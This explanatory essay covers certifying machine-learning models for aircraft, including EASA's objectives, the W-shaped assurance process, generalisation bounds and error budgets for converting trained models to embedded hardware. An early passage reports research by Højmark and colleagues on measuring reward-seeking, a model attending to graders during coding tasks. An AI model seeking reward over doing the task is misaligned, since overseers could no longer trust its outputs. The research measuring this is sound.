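Text also lacks a useful measure of distance. Inserting "not" barely changes a sentence's wording but can reverse its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. A small neighbourhood around a harmful request therefore contains some harmless requests and leaves out most rewordings of the original. Engineers checked every input for the collision-avoidance networks, but they cannot do this for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens.

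Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by comparing two copies of a model after more training, so the result depends on how the weights respond to new documents. Two models could give the same answer to every possible prompt and still respond differently to that training, so reward-seeking in this sense isn't a property of a single model's input-output behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also treat it as relative to a set of situations, since a model may think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

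Developers can still state narrower requirements exactly, such as a minimum refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts. Keeping the weights within a safe region during retraining could in principle preserve that rate, but the guarantee would cover only the prompts on the list.

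## What aviation certification asks for instead

Under European aviation guidance, developers freeze the model when training ends, document how they trained it, and test the frozen model. They then show that the copy running on the aircraft behaves like the model they tested. The guidance does not require them to prove that training preserves a property, and nobody could prove this for most networks.

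The main guidance is the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in March 2024. It contains numbered objectives for companies seeking approval and describes the evidence EASA expects to accept. It covers systems that assist people or work under their oversight, but not models that keep learning in service, which EASA will not accept at this stage.

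### The W-shaped process

Engineers of conventional aircraft systems follow a V-shaped process. They split the system's requirements into smaller ones until they can write code for each, then verify each level against its requirements, from the code up to the whole system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that existing standards are insufficient for AI because its development depends more on data than on requirements.

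EASA and the company Daedalean therefore added a second V, which makes a W. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) lists the steps. For a network that estimates a helicopter's weight from flight data, they would go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write the requirements and define the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the model must work.
2. They collect data and divide them into training, validation and test sets. The test set shares no data points with the others.
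3. Before training, they choose the architecture, the loss and the way to set the starting weights. They also set acceptable levels of accuracy, stability and robustness.
4. They train models and compare them on the validation data until one performs well enough.
5. They verify this model on the test data. If it falls short, they return to an earlier step and may need a new test set.
6. They write a full description of the verified model and convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware.
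7. They verify the converted model and integrate it into the aircraft system. A separate review confirms that the work on the data and the training was complete.

In the first half of the W, which ends at step 5, engineers test or analyse the model to find out whether it has a property. They have to preserve a property only in the second half, where Objective IMP-06 requires the applicant to verify that converting the model has not adversely altered its defined properties.

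### Objectives on stability and robustness

EASA separates the stability of the training procedure from the stability of the model it produces:

| Objective | What the applicant must provide | Changes to consider |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | An analysis of the learning algorithm's stability | Replaced data points, noise, wrong labels, different starting weights, optimisers or other settings |
| LM-12 | Verification of the trained model's stability across its whole operational design domain | Fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, in normal and unusual cases |
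| LM-13 | Verification of the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Snow or fog, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs chosen to cause errors |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | The same two checks on the converted model | Much the same as for LM-12 and LM-13 |

Local robustness is closest to what EASA calls the stability of the trained model. EASA uses "robustness" for adverse conditions, including deliberate attacks.

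LM-11 addresses the problem that similar training runs can produce different models. To meet this objective, an applicant might train the weight estimator 20 times with different seeds and a few wrong labels, then report how much the estimates for the same flight differ. LM-11 sets no limit on the differences. The analysis shows how much the result can vary between similar training runs, but the aircraft will carry only one of the 20 models, and LM-12 and LM-13 apply to that one.

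For LM-13, EASA considers formal methods promising but says they appear to be limited to local evaluations. It also suggests retraining the model on counterexamples that a solver finds. The applicant then has to verify the new model.

### Rules still in draft

In early December 2026, no European document on machine learning in aircraft was a final rule or standard. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the issue's opening chapters, reports that the new issue keeps the W-shaped process. Engineers cannot trace a network's answers to written requirements, so they show instead that the model is operating within the conditions they declared for it.

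The demands behind LM-12 and LM-13 seem likely to remain. EASA (2026) still lists robustness testing as part of the evidence for an AI system in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It also suggests that authorities ask applicants how they verified a model's generalisation and robustness.

EASA is also preparing binding rules. In November 2025, it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the European Union's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the comment period closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

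The industry standard is also late. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow in June 2027.

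Valot and colleagues noted in 2025 that the draft standard and the 2024 concept paper cover only functions whose failure would have minor or major consequences, the least critical categories.

### What the available methods can deliver

Some of EASA's objectives are hard to meet with current methods. Objective LM-04 requires a bound on the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in use. One classical bound is

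gap < √((d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The *VC dimension* d is the largest number of points that the model family can label in every possible way using two labels. It tends to grow with the number of weights. If d is 10,000, n is a million and δ is 0.01, the bound is 0.23. A model that is wrong on 1 per cent of its training examples could then be wrong up to 24 per cent of the time in use. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples.

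EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks. It allows applicants to instead use a bound from testing, which does not depend on model size. The margin used earlier for safe retraining is a bound of this kind. Both kinds of bound concern average error, so neither establishes local robustness.

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting the objectives. Three French organisations, Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, tried methods on air traffic control speech, images of aircraft damage and the ACAS Xu tables. The *MLEAP Final Report*, from May 2024, warns that some generalisation measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with actual generalisation. An applicant who relied on one of these measures could choose the worse of two models.

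The project also looked for ways to show that a data set is complete and representative. It identified more than 15 factors that affect this, but no method it tested could measure even a few of them separately. The methods help organise an assessment, but none was sufficient alone, and experts still have to interpret the results.

In a project called ForMuLA, EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a real aviation model, a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for use in maintenance on the ground. In April 2023, they reported that these methods, supported by statistics, had provided evidence about the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. They concluded that the tools needed further development to handle larger models and inputs with many values. The same difficulty with scale prevents verifiers from proving much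 about adversarially trained image networks.

### Copying a finished model

In the second half of the W, engineers have a finished model to check against, which they lacked during training. The model gives a definite answer to any input, so they can run it and the copy on the same input and compare the answers.

Valot and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research institute ONERA, define preservation for this step. The copy must implement the model's written description and meet every accuracy requirement that the trained model met on the test data. The description contains the network's operations and weights but no loss function or learning rate, because training is already finished.

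They turn the definition into an error budget. Suppose no answer may be off by more than 0.10, and the trained model's largest error on the test data is 0.07. The copy may then deviate from the trained model by 0.03, because

|copy − truth| ≤ |copy − model| + |model − truth| ≤ 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.10

The engineer who checks the copy needs only the trained model's outputs and the figure of 0.03, so they can compare the copy with the trained model on any number of unlabelled inputs. If the trained model's largest error were already 0.10, the copy would have to match the model's outputs exactly.

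How closely the copy matches depends on how much the description specifies. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

| Level | What the description specifies | A question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical operations | Which numbers to add |
| SL1 | The number format, including what happens when a result is out of range | What 127 + 1 gives in 8-bit integers, which stop at 127 |
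| SL2 | The order of operations and the approximations of functions such as the exponential | Which two of three numbers to add first |
| SL3 | How the hardware carries out and rounds each operation | Whether to round between a multiplication and an addition |

At SL3, the copy's outputs equal the trained model's bit for bit. Reaching this level takes a lot of work because engineers have to reproduce every detail of software that was not designed for aircraft. The error budget lets them stop before they reach an exact match. ONNX, a widely used format for exchanging models, only roughly provides SL0. It does not fully define what happens when a number is out of range, and a working group is preparing a stricter version for safety-related uses.

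### Two helicopter models

Valot and colleagues tested the method on the helicopter weight estimator and on a small network that estimates the loads on an aircraft. They generated code for an embedded processor and also simulated less precise number formats on an ordinary server. The table gives the largest deviation from the trained model on 4,288 test inputs for the weight estimator and 2,000 for the load estimator.

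| Number format | Weight estimator (limit 0.008) | Load estimator (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, embedded processor | 0.0000007, passes | 0.0000007, passes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003, passes | 0.002, passes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16, fewer digits) | 0.02, fails | 0.01, fails |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004, passes | 0.002, passes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002, passes | 0.01, fails |
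| 12-bit integers | 0.02, fails | 0.03, fails |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03, fails | 0.1, fails |

The published figures have only one digit, so the two failures at 0.01 may have been rounded down from values above the limit of 0.015.

The limits themselves seem too generous. For both models, the strictest limit comes from R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains. R² depends on the average squared error. The formula for how much a deviation can increase that error uses the model's *bias*, its average error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose the model's errors on two inputs are +1 and −1, and the copy moves each answer 0.1 farther from the truth. The bias is zero, so the formula gives a maximum increase of 0.01 in the average squared error. The actual increase is 0.21, from 1 to 1.21.

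Using the average size of the errors instead of the bias would give a safe limit. With the published figures, that limit is about 0.003 for both models. The copies on the embedded processor still pass easily, since their deviations are more than 4,000 times smaller. The FP16 copy of the weight estimator becomes borderline.

Rounding does far less damage here than in training, where small differences can grow from step to step. In a copy, a rounding error passes through a few layers only once.

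### Between the test inputs

A deviation of at most 0.03 on the test inputs does not guarantee the same limit on other inputs. Suppose the copy uses 8-bit integers, and the test inputs never raise a certain unit's value above 120, but an untested input close to one of them raises it to 130. If the hardware wraps around when a number is too large, it stores 130 as −126, and the copy's answer may be far from the trained model's. The copy might therefore not be locally robust around that test input, even if the trained model has been proved to be.

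Robustness would carry over from the trained model to the copy if the difference between their outputs were limited for every input in the neighbourhood. If the trained model's output moves by at most δ there, and the copy's output never differs from it by more than ε, the copy's output moves by at most δ + 2ε. For example, a proved movement of at most 0.14 and a difference of at most 0.03 give a limit of 0.20. Engineers can hope to prove a limit on the difference for a small network, because they know its weights and how much rounding error each operation can introduce.

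For simplicity, Valot and colleagues sampled the deviation on test inputs and left a sound proof to future work. They also suggest bounding the probability that the deviation exceeds its limit, which might require choosing the inputs in a special way. They doubt that the test set is enough to check an implementation, although EASA's objective on the copy's performance, IMP-08, relies on it. Objectives IMP-09 and IMP-10 add checks of the copy's stability and robustness, but applicants can meet these with selected cases too.

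### Judging the weights or the training

Once the weights are frozen, they determine every answer the model will give, no matter how training produced them. One view is that certifiers should therefore judge only the final weights, using a certification data set that played no part in development. Engineers already reason this way about compilers when they check the compiled code instead of proving the compiler correct.

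EASA accepts similar reasoning for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. In its conference paper, EASA writes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The training software is also a tool, and its output is the model's weights. Objective LM-03 ties the qualification of the training environment to how much the applicant relies on it.

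The argument is sound when the verification is complete, as with a Safety Net, or when the property holds by design. In either case, records of the training would add little to the evidence for that property.

A certification data set is only a sample. If a model passes N independent tests without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 cases therefore takes about 300,000 tests, all of them passed. Even then, the result holds only for inputs drawn from the same source. It also does not rule out a harmful input close to one that passed.

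The result also depends on how many models the developer has tried. Suppose the test has 300 examples, and every model the developer trains fails on 1 per cent of inputs. Each model has about a 5 per cent chance of passing without a failure. If the developer tests 20 such models, and their results are independent, at least one has a 63 per cent chance of passing. The certifier could tell whether this happened from a record of the training and testing, but not from the final weights. EASA warns that retraining after a failed test may invalidate the test set.

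EASA therefore asks for evidence about the process as well. Applicants must document the results of training, including the training curves, and show that the training process is reproducible. They must put under version control both the data sets and the tools that transformed them, and be able to trace each data set to its source. EASA's reason is that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

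That claim is too strong for frozen weights, which behave the same way whatever their history. It is more convincing when applied to evidence, because a test result means little unless the certifier knows where the test data came from and whether the developer used it to choose the model. MLEAP's difficulties with measuring representativeness make the data's history more important, since nobody can reliably judge a data set by examining it alone.

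Evidence about the training process cannot replace tests of the final model or proofs about it, because a well-documented training procedure can satisfy LM-11 and still produce a fragile network every time.
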